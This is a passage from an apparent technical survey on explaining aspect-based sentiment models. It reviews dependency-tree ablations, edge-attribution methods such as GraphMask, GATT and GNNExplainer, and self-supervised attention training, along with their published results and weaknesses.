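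The GraphMerge paper argues that closeness between words can't by itself explain the graph networks' better results, because in BERT every word can attend directly to every other and plain BERT did worse. However, the graph networks also get extra position vectors, which plain BERT does not. When both these vectors and the direction of the links were removed, GraphMerge fell to 84.16% on restaurants and 78.09% on laptops, about the same as with a single parser. A more direct test of whether grammar matters here would have been to add random links to one parser's tree until it had as many links as the combined graph.

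GraphMerge's advantage over plain BERT also depends on which BERT result is used as the baseline. Plain BERT scored 83.43% on restaurants in Hou and colleagues' study, but 85.35% in Dai and colleagues' and 85.65% in Du and colleagues', both above GraphMerge's 85.16%. Hou and colleagues held back 5% of the training data for tuning, which may explain part of the gap. A fairer comparison is within their own study, where GraphMerge beat plain BERT on restaurants and did slightly better on ARTS.

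### Recent ablations

Newer papers usually remove the tree instead of replacing it. *Leveraging Deep Neural Networks for Aspect-Based Sentiment Classification* (2025) removes its dependency tree and credits the tree with a notable improvement. In *OTESGN* (2025), removing the syntactic mask lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on restaurants and 7.1 on Twitter. Both drops are larger than the 2.5 points that Dai and colleagues lost at most when they replaced parses with chains. But removing a component also changes how the rest of the network works, so we can't tell how much of the drop a chain would have prevented.

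The closest thing to a replacement experiment from 2026 is in the multimodal study by Wang and colleagues, whose models receive the dependency links as text along with a tweet and its image. The researchers replaced the word furthest from the aspect in the tree with a long string of nonsense. Accuracy fell somewhat when the models received the whole tree or links up to three steps from the aspect, but hardly changed when the limit was one or two steps. This shows that nonsense in the prompt can lower accuracy, but it doesn't test the effect of grammar, because the links near the aspect stayed correct.

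In a more useful comparison from the same study, the researchers gave the models supertags instead of dependency links. Supertags describe what each word can combine with grammatically, but not which words it does combine with. These are the accuracies of the fine-tuned models on two sets of tweets, from 2015 and 2017.

| Model | Tweets | No syntax | Links within two steps | Supertags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
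| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2015 | 72.8% | 77.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2015 | 73.6% | 76.7% | 76.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 2015 | 73.5% | 75.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2017 | 70.4% | 73.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2017 | 71.1% | 73.6% | 73.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 2017 | 72.1% | 74.1% | 73.5% |

For the two Qwen models, supertags give at least 80% of the improvement that links give. The supertag prompt doesn't link an aspect to its opinion word, so most of the improvement doesn't require that link. The models may benefit from grammatical information about single words, or simply from seeing the text a second time in another form. The researchers didn't test a prompt with the right words and scrambled links, which would help to decide between these explanations.

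### Why similar accuracy doesn't mean unused edges

ASGCN may still rely on its dependency tree despite the chain results, because the version with the chain is a separately trained model. As with ROAR, retraining can lead the network to a different solution. One network may learn that "service" is negative from its direct link to "dreadful", while the other gets the same information through "was". Both predictions could then depend entirely on the edges, and cutting the link to "dreadful" in the first network might change its label.

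Similar average accuracies can also hide large differences in which cases each version gets right. On the 1,120 restaurant cases, the parser version's 81.42% and the chain version's 80.89% correspond to about 208 and 214 errors. If the parser version's errors are all among the chain version's, the two differ in correctness on only six cases. If they share no errors, they differ on 422, more than a third of the test set. Dai and colleagues report only accuracy and F1, which can't distinguish between these extremes. Counting the cases that only one version gets right would show how often they differ, particularly for sentences where the opinion word is far from its aspect, although two runs with the same tree would also disagree on some cases.

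A larger drop in accuracy doesn't show that a particular link decided a particular prediction either. R-GAT loses more accuracy than ASGCN without its parse, but it could still have predicted "negative" for the service from the word "dreadful" alone, whatever the dependency label on the link.

The replacement experiments undermine the common argument that an accurate model with a dependency tree must be using the tree to find the opinion word. A network can be nearly as accurate with a chain, and RoBERTa can be as accurate with no tree. To show that a dependency path explains a prediction, researchers need to test the trained model by changing its edges while keeping its parameters fixed.

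## Methods that test single graph edges

Several methods estimate how much each edge contributes to a single prediction without changing the trained network. They have mostly been tried on question answering, citation networks and artificial graphs, but most would also work on aspect-based models.

### What one edge does in a network with several layers

A graph network uses each edge of a dependency tree once in every layer, although a drawing of the tree shows the edge only once. Suppose the aspect is "service" in "great food but the service was dreadful!" and the network has two layers. This table lists every two-step route that ends at "service", including those that use a word's link to itself.

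| Word reached after layer 1 | Possible starting words |
|---|---|
| dreadful | dreadful, food, but, was, service |
| service | service, the, dreadful |
| the | the, service |

Six of the ten routes use the edge between "service" and "dreadful". These are the five in the first row and the one in the second row that starts at "dreadful". Cutting this edge therefore removes the word "dreadful" along with whatever it received from "food", "but" and "was" in the first layer.

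The same edge can be essential in one layer and have no effect in another, so a single edge weight can't represent its role in both. In ASGCN, Zhang and colleagues weight words by position to reduce the effect of parsing errors. The aspect's own weight is zero, so anything the aspect "service" receives in layer 1 is erased before layer 2. The edge from "dreadful" to "service" therefore has no effect in layer 1, but in layer 2 it is the only way for the vector at "dreadful" to reach "service" through the graph.

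The LSTM mixes information from different words into each word's vector before the graph layers run. If the vector for "the" contains some of the sentiment of "dreadful", that sentiment can still reach "service" through the edge from "the", even after the edge from "dreadful" is removed.

### GraphMask

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) presented GraphMask, a method that looks for unnecessary messages in a trained network. It handles each layer separately, so it can drop an edge in layer 1 and keep it in layer 2.

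Simply deleting edges causes a problem, because many networks divide by the number of links a word has. In ASGCN, the sum for "service" is divided by 4. Without the link to "dreadful", it would be divided by 3, and the message from "the" would count for a third more. The prediction could change for this reason alone. GraphMask avoids this by leaving the edge in place and replacing its message:

$$\tilde m_{uv}^{(k)} = z_{uv}^{(k)}\,m_{uv}^{(k)} + \left(1 - z_{uv}^{(k)}\right) b^{(k)}$$

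Here $m_{uv}^{(k)}$ is the message from word $u$ to word $v$ in layer $k$, and $b^{(k)}$ is a learned baseline vector, the same for every edge in that layer. The gate $z$ is 1 if the message stays and 0 if the baseline replaces it. Explaining a prediction takes four steps:

1. Run the trained network on the sentence and record all the word vectors and messages.
2. Compute a gate for each message. A small extra network does this from the message itself and the vectors of the two words it connects.
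3. Run the original network again with the baseline in place of every message whose gate is 0.
4. Check that the prediction is still the same. If it is, the replaced messages were superfluous.

Training fits the gate network and the baselines on many examples and leaves the original network's parameters fixed. It minimises the number of messages kept while limiting the change in output to a small tolerance. This limit applies to the training data as a whole, so step 4 is still necessary for each sentence.

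### Hindsight bias

Schlichtkrull and colleagues show that searching each sentence separately for the smallest set of edges that gives the same prediction leads to what they call hindsight bias. A search that starts from the known prediction can find a few edges that reproduce it, even though the model used many more. In "the waiter was slow and rude", either adjective is enough for a negative label, so the search would keep the edge to one of them and drop the other, although the model may well have used both.

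They tested this on an artificial task where the right explanation is known. Each graph has a central node with 6 to 12 coloured edges, and the network must decide whether one given colour has more edges than another. The network gets every case right, which requires counting all the edges of both colours. A faithful explanation should therefore contain all of these edges and no others.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
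|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest set of edges | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each example separately | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

GNNExplainer is a widely used method that fits a separate mask over the edges of each example. The edges it selected were all correct, but it found only a sixth of the correct edges. When the first colour was more common, one edge of that colour was enough to reproduce the answer. Otherwise, the search could drop every edge, because the network outputs "no" for an empty graph. Something similar could happen in ABSA if a model predicts "positive" when no messages get through. A search for the smallest explanation would then return no edges for most positive predictions.

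GraphMask avoids hindsight bias because its gate network learns one rule for all examples and doesn't receive the final prediction. But this task suits it unusually well, since the relevance of an edge depends only on its colour and the two colours in the question, all of which the gate network receives. In a sentence, whether an edge matters may depend on a word elsewhere. The gate can use that word only if the vectors at the two ends of the edge already contain information about it.

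### What GraphMask found in language models

Schlichtkrull and colleagues then applied GraphMask to a question-answering network whose nodes are mentions of people, places and other things in a set of documents. GraphMask kept 27% of the messages, and accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 58.6%. Removing a random quarter of the remaining messages lowered accuracy to 55.2%, which shows that those messages mattered.

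The next table shows how three methods divide importance among the network's layers and how accurate the network is when all the edges in one layer are dropped.

| Layer | GNNExplainer | Integrated Gradients | GraphMask | Accuracy without the layer's edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 4.3% | 11.3% | 51.6% | 33.1% |
| Middle | 11.9% | 33.0% | 28.8% | 41.6% |
| Top | 83.8% | 55.7% | 19.6% | 52.0% |

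Only GraphMask ranks the bottom layer as the most important, and removing that layer lowers accuracy the most, to 33.1%. This is good evidence against GNNExplainer here, but the 33.1% may overstate how much the layer matters. Accuracy was still 45.2% after the removal of all the messages that GraphMask had kept, in every layer, which should do more damage than removing one layer. The likely explanation is that the messages were replaced with baselines in the 45.2% test but deleted outright in the 33.1% test.

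A path of retained edges connected the question to the predicted answer in 72.1% of cases, but it also connected the question to the average candidate answer in 69.2%. Knowing that a path existed was therefore almost no help in predicting which answer the network would choose. The network also used edges between expressions that refer to the same thing, which an earlier ablation had found to help only marginally. It relied on them mainly where the names didn't match, so their small effect on average accuracy had hidden their use in harder cases.

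The semantic role labelling experiment is closer to ABSA. The task is to find the words that fill the roles of a given verb or noun, such as who performed an action. The model runs an LSTM and then one graph layer over an automatic dependency parse. ASGCN is similar but has two graph layers. When GraphMask replaced 96% of the messages, F1 fell by about 0.6 points. Replacing the remaining 4% as well lowered F1 from 86.6 to 63.8, so the graph layer mattered, but only through a few edges.

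Schlichtkrull and colleagues also examined the dependency paths between each verb or noun and the words the model assigned to its roles, and calculated the percentage of these paths on which GraphMask kept no edges.

| Links in the path | Verbs | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 89% |
| 3 or more | 79% | 73% |

The model needed nearly all the direct links, but most of the long paths contained no edge that it needed. With a single graph layer, information can't travel the whole length of a long path through the graph, so the LSTM must carry it most of the way. For an ABSA model with an LSTM, a direct link between "service" and "dreadful" is therefore a more credible explanation than a three-link path, whose edges the model could usually do without.

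This model also multiplies every message by a weight between 0 and 1. Dropping the messages with especially low weights, 42% of the total, lowered F1 by 16.1 points. GraphMask had dropped more than twice as many with almost no loss. The comparison is slightly unfair if the low-weight messages were deleted without a baseline in their place, but the gap is very large. The weights seem to adjust the scale of the messages rather than mark the important ones.

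### Multiplying attention along each route

Some graph networks compute their edge weights by attention. In a graph attention network (GAT), a softmax makes the weights of each word's incoming edges add up to one, and the attentional heads of R-GAT are similar. Researchers usually explain such a network by averaging an edge's weights over the layers. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that averaging wastes the information in the weights and proposes a method called GATT.

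GATT finds every route by which an edge can affect the node whose label is to be explained. On each route, it multiplies the edge's weight by all the attention weights that come after it, and then it adds up the results. With two layers, the score of the edge from $i$ to $j$ for a target node $v$ is

$$\phi_{i \to j} = \alpha^{(1)}_{i \to j}\,\alpha^{(2)}_{j \to v} + [j = v]\,\alpha^{(2)}_{i \to v}$$

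where $[j=v]$ is 1 if the edge ends at the target and 0 otherwise.

In the paper's example, the edge runs from node 40 to the target, node 27. Its weight is 0.25 in the second layer, which feeds directly into the prediction. Its weight is 0.9 in the first layer, but the result then passes through node 27's link to itself, which also has a weight of 0.25. The edge's score is therefore 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475.

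Averaging would give this edge 0.575. If a more distant edge, from node 70 to node 40, had a weight of 0.9 in both layers (an invented number), its average would be 0.9, and it would look more important than the direct edge. But the distant edge can affect node 27 only in the first layer, and its information then passes through a weight of 0.25. GATT therefore gives it 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, less than half the score of the direct edge.

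Shin and colleagues measured faithfulness by weakening one edge at a time and recording the fall in the model's confidence. They did this for 100 nodes in each of seven networks of research papers or web pages. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations between the edge scores and the fall in confidence. GATv2 is a later version of GAT that computes attention more flexibly.

| Network | GATT | Averaged attention |
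|---|---|---|
| GAT, two layers | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.08 to 0.37 |
| GAT, three layers | 0.69 to 0.87 | 0.05 to 0.31 |
| GATv2, two layers | 0.05 to 0.27 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| GATv2, three layers | 0.03 to 0.17 | −0.05 to 0.05 |

For GAT, this is some of the best evidence in favour of attention. It is also relevant to the dispute over attention in text models, because the same weights can look uninformative or quite faithful depending on how one combines them. The results for GATv2 are much weaker. GATT was still fairly good at identifying the edges that changed GATv2's label, but its scores were a poor guide to how much the model's confidence changed.

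The way Shin and colleagues weaken edges may be part of the problem. They set an edge's attention score to zero before the softmax, to avoid the unusual inputs that deletion creates. But this raises the edge's weight if the score was negative, and barely changes it if the score was already near zero, even though deleting the edge might have had a large effect.

It is also unclear how much of GATT's success comes from attention. On Cora, one of the citation networks, the correlation for a two-layer GAT was 0.85 with GATT and 0.18 with averaging. A simpler version, which sums an edge's weights over all the routes without multiplying them by later weights, reached 0.77. Most of the improvement therefore comes from accounting for where and how often an edge occurs on the routes to the target. None of the variants replaces the attention weights with equal weights, which would show how much the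 attention weights contribute.

ASGCN has no attention on its edges, but we can do a similar multiplication with its fixed factors. In layer 2, the message from "dreadful" to "service" is scaled by 6/8 for position and 1/4 for the number of links, which gives 0.19. The edge from "food" to "dreadful" gets 5/8 × 1/6 in layer 1, and multiplying this by 0.19 gives 0.02. However, these numbers would be the same in an untrained ASGCN. They show which edges are well placed to influence the prediction, but which edges actually influence it depends on the trained parameters.

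Shin and colleagues also compared GATT with other methods on artificial graphs with planted explanations. GraphMask did badly on these, and was barely better than random on graphs with house-shaped patterns attached, where the edges of the house are supposed to be the right explanation. This is hard to reconcile with its 99.4 on the colour-counting task, but the planted explanation may be wrong. The network received each node's number of links as an input, so it may not have needed every edge of the house to recognise it. An explanation that left out the unnecessary edges would then be faithful but score low.

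### Edge gradients and GNNExplainer

Another way to test edges is to give each one an adjustable strength $\omega$, normally 1, and compute the edge gradient, which is how the output would respond to a small change in $\omega$. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all the edges at once, whereas deleting edges requires a new run for each.

GNNExplainer also gives each edge a strength between 0 and 1. It adjusts these strengths by gradient descent to keep the original label likely, with a penalty for keeping many edges. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, prove that under certain conditions this amounts to checking the sign of each gradient. An edge's strength then goes to 1 if strengthening it always makes the label more likely, and to 0 if strengthening it always makes the label less likely.

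They confirmed this on a task where a node's label depends on whether it has more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's masks were almost identical to a list of the edges with positive gradients (cosine similarity 0.998). Edges that counted against the label got zero, as did edges that didn't matter. Running GNNExplainer again with the opposite label recovered the edges that counted against the original label.

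GNNExplainer masks have a serious limitation for sentences with two opinions. Suppose a model labels the food positive even though "dreadful" links directly to "food" in the tree. The model may have ignored that link or used it as evidence against the label. The mask would probably be zero in both cases, while a signed edge gradient could distinguish them.

Gradients are also limited because they describe only the effects of small changes. The same researchers varied the strength of each edge from 1 down to 0 and checked whether its gradient changed sign. Few gradients did when the network classified single nodes, but almost all did when it classified whole graphs. The whole-graph datasets included Graph-SST2, which turns the film-review sentences of SST into graphs. For such models, the gradient at full strength may not even give the right direction of an edge's effect. A sentence tree has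 few enough edges to remove or replace one by one, so there is little reason to rely on gradients alone.

### Explanations that change between runs

GNNExplainer can also give different explanations for the same prediction. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) reports running it five times on each of five datasets of artificial graphs and molecules. Between any two runs, 36.8% of the explanation's edges differed on average in the best case and 76.9% in the worst. On one of the molecule datasets, where explanations have six edges, more than four typically changed. By comparison, GraphMask's choices in the language experiments agreed fairly well across five random seeds, with a kappa of 0.65 to 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

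In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) found that GNNExplainer's results also varied with the network's architecture, number of layers and random seed, although every network classified the graphs perfectly. This is weaker evidence against the method, because a new seed produces a new network, which may really use different information, and because the study measured the importance of node features rather than edges.

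A large benchmark seems to contradict these results. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) generated about two million explanations with eight methods and found that stability was generally high. But their stability measure is lenient. It is 1 minus half the distance between two lists of edge scores, after both are scaled to unit length. Two lists that give positive scores to entirely different edges would still get 0.29, and small shifts in the scores can change which edges rank highest without lowering the measure much.

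The benchmark results were less favourable on pertinence, Nerini and colleagues' term for a measure of faithfulness. Pertinence is the share of steps at which removing edges in the explanation's order lowers the output more than removing them in a random order. Several widely used methods did poorly on it, so an explanation can be almost the same on every run and still be unfaithful.

Results from one kind of graph may not carry over to graphs made from text either. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark, found that GNNExplainer explained the labels of single nodes better than gradient methods did, but had the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on graphs made from film reviews.

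### Edges that work together

Testing edges one at a time has the same weakness as deleting words one at a time. Suppose the parser makes "was" the head of both "service" and "dreadful", so the path between them has two edges. If information along this path adds 3 points to the model's score for "negative", cutting either edge removes all 3 points. Adding the two single-edge effects then overstates the path's contribution as 6 points.

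In *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) prove that the output of a graph convolutional network with more than one graph layer isn't a linear function of the edges, even for small changes. This is because information on a two-edge path is multiplied by the strengths of both edges. A list of separate edge scores can't represent such a product exactly, no matter how the scores are computed.

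For two edges $a$ and $b$, a simple measure of their joint effect is

$$I(a,b) = f(G) - f(G \setminus a) - f(G \setminus b) + f(G \setminus \{a,b\})$$

where $f(G)$ is the model's score with the full graph and $G \setminus a$ is the graph without edge $a$. In the example with "was", this is 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3, and the positive value means that the edges need each other. If either of two edges were enough for the full 3 points, we would get 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3. Each single-edge effect would then be zero, and both edges would wrongly look superfluous.

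Recent methods extend this measure. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) covers groups of nodes of any size, and *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) scores each pair of nodes that share an edge. The nodes in a sentence's graph are its words, so these scores are for words. A high score for "service" and "dreadful" would show that the two words matter jointly, but the LSTM could have combined them before the graph layers did.

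Another approach scores whole routes through the network. He, Rafiey and colleagues describe how to find the most relevant route exactly instead of approximating it. They tested their method on an artificial task, predicting each node's distance from the nearest infected node. It recovered the true path of infection in 99.1% of cases, compared with 91.1% for an earlier approximation.

### Testing the path between "service" and "dreadful"

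Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on an aspect-based sentiment model. The closest studies use models that give each sentence one label. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) scores routes through the dependency trees of SST sentences. In a sentence with mixed opinions, it found that "the best movies" counted towards a positive label and "boring pictures" counted against it. It also found two sentences that the network had labelled positive for bad reasons. These are individual examples, but they show that the method can expose errors as well as confirm what a reader expects.

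*FSX* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) weakens one message in one layer at a time and records how much the output changes. It uses the most influential messages to select a small part of the graph, then scores the words in that part jointly. On sentiment graphs made from SST and from tweets, removing the words that FSX ranked highest generally lowered the model's confidence more than removing those chosen by GNNExplainer and three other methods. Because this test removes words, it doesn't show whether FSX's scores for single messages are right. FSX also ignores the sign of each change, so it can't separate messages that support a label from those that count against it.

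A test on ASGCN could combine these ideas:

1. Run the trained model on the sentence with "service" as the aspect and record its confidence in "negative".
2. In layer 2, replace the message from "dreadful" to "service" with a baseline, such as the average message in that layer, and record the confidence again.
3. Do the same for every other message in both layers, keeping the sign of each change.
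4. Replace pairs of messages, to find edges that work together or stand in for each other.
5. Put all the messages back, mask the word "dreadful" itself and run the whole model again.

These tests take little compute, since a tree for a 20-word sentence has only 19 edges and 171 pairs of edges. Reporting the effect of every replacement, instead of searching for the smallest set of edges that preserves the label, also avoids hindsight bias.

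The last step is needed to interpret the others. Suppose the confidence is 0.95 initially, 0.91 without the message and 0.40 without the word (again, invented numbers). The model depends on "dreadful" but hardly on the edge, so a drawing of the dependency path would be a misleading explanation of a correct prediction. This outcome is quite possible in ASGCN, because the graph affects only the attention weights over the LSTM states. If the confidence instead fell to 0.45 without the message, the edge would be a good explanation.

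Testing one sentence would prove little, so researchers should repeat the test on all 1,120 restaurant cases, including those the model gets wrong. They should also compare the edges on the path to the opinion word with other edges equally close to the aspect, since closer edges tend to matter more whatever words they connect. The same test on R-GAT could show whether direct links to opinion modifiers cause its errors on neutral cases.

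## Training attention to fall on the right words

If attention often misses the words that a model uses, researchers can train it to focus on them. Zhong and colleagues did this with human rationales, but these are expensive to collect and the SemEval annotators didn't mark any. Other researchers get their training targets from the model itself, by estimating which words affect its predictions.

Papers on these methods usually report "better" attention, which can mean that the model classifies more cases correctly, that its heat maps look more sensible, or that its attention does better on a faithfulness test, such as deleting the words with the highest attention weights. A model can improve in any one of these ways without improving in the others.

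### Progressive self-supervised attention

Jialong Tang (not Duyu Tang, who created MemNet), Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Progressive Self-Supervised Attention Learning for Aspect-Level Sentiment Analysis*, wanted to stop attention from concentrating on a few frequent words. In their example, "small" often appears in complaints about a place, so the model learns to attend to it and neglect "crowded". It then wrongly labels "At lunch time, the place is crowded" positive.

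Their method hides the words that already get the most attention, so that others can take their place:

1. Train the model normally.
2. Predict the sentiment of every training sentence, with any words found in earlier rounds masked.
3. If the attention is concentrated enough, take the word with the highest weight. Mark it as helpful if the prediction was right and as misleading if it was wrong.
4. Train further on the partly masked sentences, then mask the new words too and return to step 2. Do this for up to five rounds.
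5. Train a final model on the complete sentences, with an extra penalty when its attention differs from the marks.

The table follows one training sentence, "The place is small and crowded but the service is quick." The aspect is "place" and the correct label is negative. Entropy measures how evenly the attention is spread, and the model selects a word only if the entropy is below 3.0.

| Round | Masked words | Prediction | Entropy | Word taken | Mark |
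|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | negative | 2.38 | small | helpful |
| 2 | small | negative | 2.59 | crowded | helpful |
| 3 | small, crowded | positive | 2.66 | quick | misleading |
| 4 | small, crowded, quick | negative | 3.07 | none | |

In the final training, the helpful words share the attention equally and the misleading ones should get none. The targets here are 0.5 for "small", 0.5 for "crowded" and 0 for "quick". The loss is

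$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \gamma\, d(\alpha, \hat\alpha)$$

where $d$ is a Euclidean distance between the model's weights $\alpha$ and the targets $\hat\alpha$ on the marked words, and $\gamma$ is 0.1 or 0.5 depending on the dataset.

The entropy threshold is the same for all sentence lengths. The values in the table appear to be in bits, and uniform attention over eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. A shorter sentence would therefore always pass the test, even if its attention were almost uniform.

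Tang and colleagues applied the method to a version of MemNet and to TNet-ATT, which runs LSTMs before its attention layer. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points on the laptop, restaurant and Twitter data. The same amount of extra training without the marks made almost no difference.

In two example sentences, the new training changed the attention weights and corrected the predicted label. TNet-ATT had labelled "The folding chair i was seated at was uncomfortable" neutral, with a weight of 0.0056 on "uncomfortable", which occurs in only two training sentences. After the new training, the weight was 0.2940 and the label was negative. In the other sentence, about slow food and "cute waiters", the weight on "cute" fell from 0.1090 to 0.0062 and the label for the food changed from positive to neutral.

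These heat maps look better, but the final training changes the whole model, so the weight on "uncomfortable" and the label could have changed together without one causing the other. The researchers didn't check this by restoring the old weight or masking the word.

### Using attention to correct attention

The method is partly circular. Tang and colleagues start from the observation that attention overlooks important words, but they use attention to choose the words for their training targets. They assume that the word with the highest weight has the greatest impact on the prediction, which the experiments on attention had called into question.

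Checking the predictions against the correct labels only partly removes the circularity. A correct prediction doesn't show that the most heavily weighted word was responsible for it, so the method can mark an irrelevant word as helpful and then train the model to attend to it.

The assumption is more reasonable for MemNet, which applies attention to plain word vectors, than for TNet-ATT, which applies it after LSTMs have mixed information from other words into each word's vector.

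The procedure is also close to a test of its underlying assumption, because it masks the top word and predicts again. Recording the model's confidence before and after masking, without training in between, would have given the researchers a leave-one-out score for every word they marked.

### Choosing the words by gradient

The same group responded to this problem in a longer article. Su, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Models with Progressive Self-supervised Attention Learning*, cite Jain and Wallace's finding that attention often disagrees with gradient-based scores, and offer a gradient score as an alternative way to choose the word in step 3. In slightly simplified form, the score of position $t$ is proportional to

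$$\left|\sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{t,k}}\,h_{t,k}\right|$$

where $y$ is the model's output and $h_{t,k}$ is entry $k$ of the hidden state. A gradient can be close to zero even for an important word if the model is already very confident, so they average the score over several copies of the sentence with random noise added.

Their example is "The screen is huge and colorful but no led backlighting", which is positive about the screen. By attention, the method marks "huge", "is" and "colorful" as helpful, so the final model should put a third of the marked attention on "is". By gradient, it marks only "huge" and "colorful" as helpful. Both versions mark "but" and "no" as misleading. (The article's table shows a correct prediction in the round where the gradient picks "but", which should have made it helpful, so the table or the text must contain a mistake.)

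These are the accuracies for each way of choosing the words. In the BERT model, the training acts on an extra attention layer on top.

| Model | Words chosen by | Laptops | Restaurants | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemNet | no marks | 68.97% | 77.32% | 67.71% |
| MemNet | attention | 70.53% | 78.75% | 69.64% |
| MemNet | gradient | 70.84% | 78.98% | 69.78% |
| TNet-ATT | no marks | 72.56% | 79.31% | 71.67% |
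| TNet-ATT | attention | 74.18% | 80.11% | 73.12% |
| TNet-ATT | gradient | 74.49% | 80.14% | 73.41% |
| BERT | no marks | 81.53% | 86.79% | 76.25% |
| BERT | random masking | 81.80% | 87.06% | 76.89% |
| BERT | attention | 82.21% | 87.45% | 77.21% |
| BERT | gradient | 82.64% | 87.86% | 77.60% |

The TNet-ATT figures are lower than those reported in 2019 because Su and colleagues found a bug in the published TNet code. When the code removed sentiment tags from the aspect words, it could also remove letters, turning "nicki/n" into "icki". The damage seems to have depended on the tag, so it may have leaked the correct label to the model. Fixing the bug lowered TNet-ATT's accuracy on Twitter by almost six points.

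Choosing words by gradient did better than choosing them by attention every time, but by less than half a point, which is at most five test cases. For BERT, masking random words gave 40% of the improvement that masking by attention gave on laptops, 41% on restaurants and 67% on Twitter. Much of the benefit of choosing words by attention may therefore come from training on masked sentences, regardless of which words are masked.

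The gradient option removes the circularity, because attention weights no longer determine their own corrections. However, the score still applies to a hidden state, which in BERT and TNet-ATT contains information from the whole sentence. The score also ignores signs, so it can select a word that counts against the predicted label. Su and colleagues judge the choice by accuracy, which doesn't show whether the final model's attention matches what the model uses to make its predictions.

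One of their examples shows why a larger weight isn't always an improvement. In a sentence complaining about a price, their BERT model with ordinary attention gives "higher" a weight of 0.636 and the version trained on gradient marks gives it 0.391, but both predict the correct label.

### Task-scaling

Chrysostomou and Aletras, in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, aimed at faithfulness directly. Their method, task-scaling, doesn't tell the model which words to attend to. It adds a factor $s_t$ to the weighted average of the hidden states:

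$$r = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \alpha_t\, s_t\, h_t$$

Unlike the hidden state, $s_t$ depends only on the word, so "dreadful" has the same $s_t$ in every sentence. In the simplest version, the model learns one number for each word in its vocabulary and multiplies it by the sum of the entries in the word's vector. A second version learns a separate number for each entry, and a third adds a small convolution. $s_t$ is meant to give the model information about each word that the encoder hasn't mixed with its context.

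They tested task-scaling with five encoders, including an LSTM and BERT, on five datasets with one label per text. The datasets include SST, IMDB, news articles and hospital notes, but no aspect-based sentiment data. F1 stayed about the same or rose slightly in most cases.

The faithfulness tests delete words from the input and run the model again. The first test deletes the top-ranked word and counts how often the label changes (higher is better). The second deletes words in order until the label changes and records the fraction deleted (lower is better). The table gives each average for the simplest version, first without task-scaling and then with it. The two scoring functions are alternative ways of computing attention.

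| Scoring function | Words ranked by | Label changes after one deletion | Words deleted before the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | attention | 8.4% → 7.3% | 44% → 39% |
| Additive | attention × gradient | 11.7% → 14.0% | 32% → 17% |
| Dot product | attention | 5.4% → 4.3% | 60% → 52% |
| Dot product | attention × gradient | 8.2% → 11.8% | 41% → 21% |

Task-scaling made the raw attention weights worse at finding the single most influential word, but somewhat better on the second test. The large improvements came only when the ranking used gradients, alone or multiplied by the attention weights. On SST, raw attention got worse on both tests.

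The formula suggests why. A task-scaled model multiplies each state by $\alpha_t s_t$, but a heat map of attention shows only $\alpha_t$. It leaves out $s_t$, the factor that was meant to make the weights more faithful. Suppose "was" has a weight of 0.5 and a factor of 0.2, while "dreadful" has a weight of 0.3 and a factor of 4. The heat map makes "was" look more important, although its state is multiplied by 0.1 and the state for "dreadful" by 1.2. The gradient of the output with respect to $\alpha_t$ contains $s_t$, so multiplying $\alpha_t$ by this gradient restores the missing factor.

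The improvement on the second test may also be due more to changes in the models than to better explanations. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that task-scaling usually lowered the fraction of deleted words for other explanation methods too, including leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients. If labels change sooner no matter which method ranks the words, the task-scaled models may depend on fewer words. Deleting words from both models' inputs in random order would help separate the two effects.

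The same problem affects their comparison with other methods. Attention multiplied by its gradient did better in 40 of 50 cases, but they computed it on models with task-scaling and computed the other methods' scores on models without it.

Task-scaling would also be of limited help in sentences with several aspects. In the food-and-service sentence, "great" and "dreadful" keep the same factors whichever aspect the model is classifying. The factors can raise both words above "was", but the attention weights still have to connect each word to the right aspect.

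### Noise instead of masks

Masking a word produces an unusual input, which can make an unimportant word look important. Feng, Lin and Ma (2023) avoid this problem in *Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification* by adding random noise to all the word vectors at once. They assume that a model tolerates more noise on words that matter less.

They first train a model and fix its parameters. For each sentence, they then look for the largest noise level $\sigma_t$ that each word can bear, by minimising

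$$\lVert \tilde v - v \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde y - y \rVert^2 - \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \sigma_t$$

Here $v$ is the vector that the classifier receives, $y$ is the prediction, and $\tilde v$ and $\tilde y$ are their values with noise. The first two terms keep the model's behaviour the same, and the last rewards more noise. (The published formula has $\log(-\sigma_t)$, which must be a misprint.) The noise levels become attention targets,

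$$\hat\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)$$

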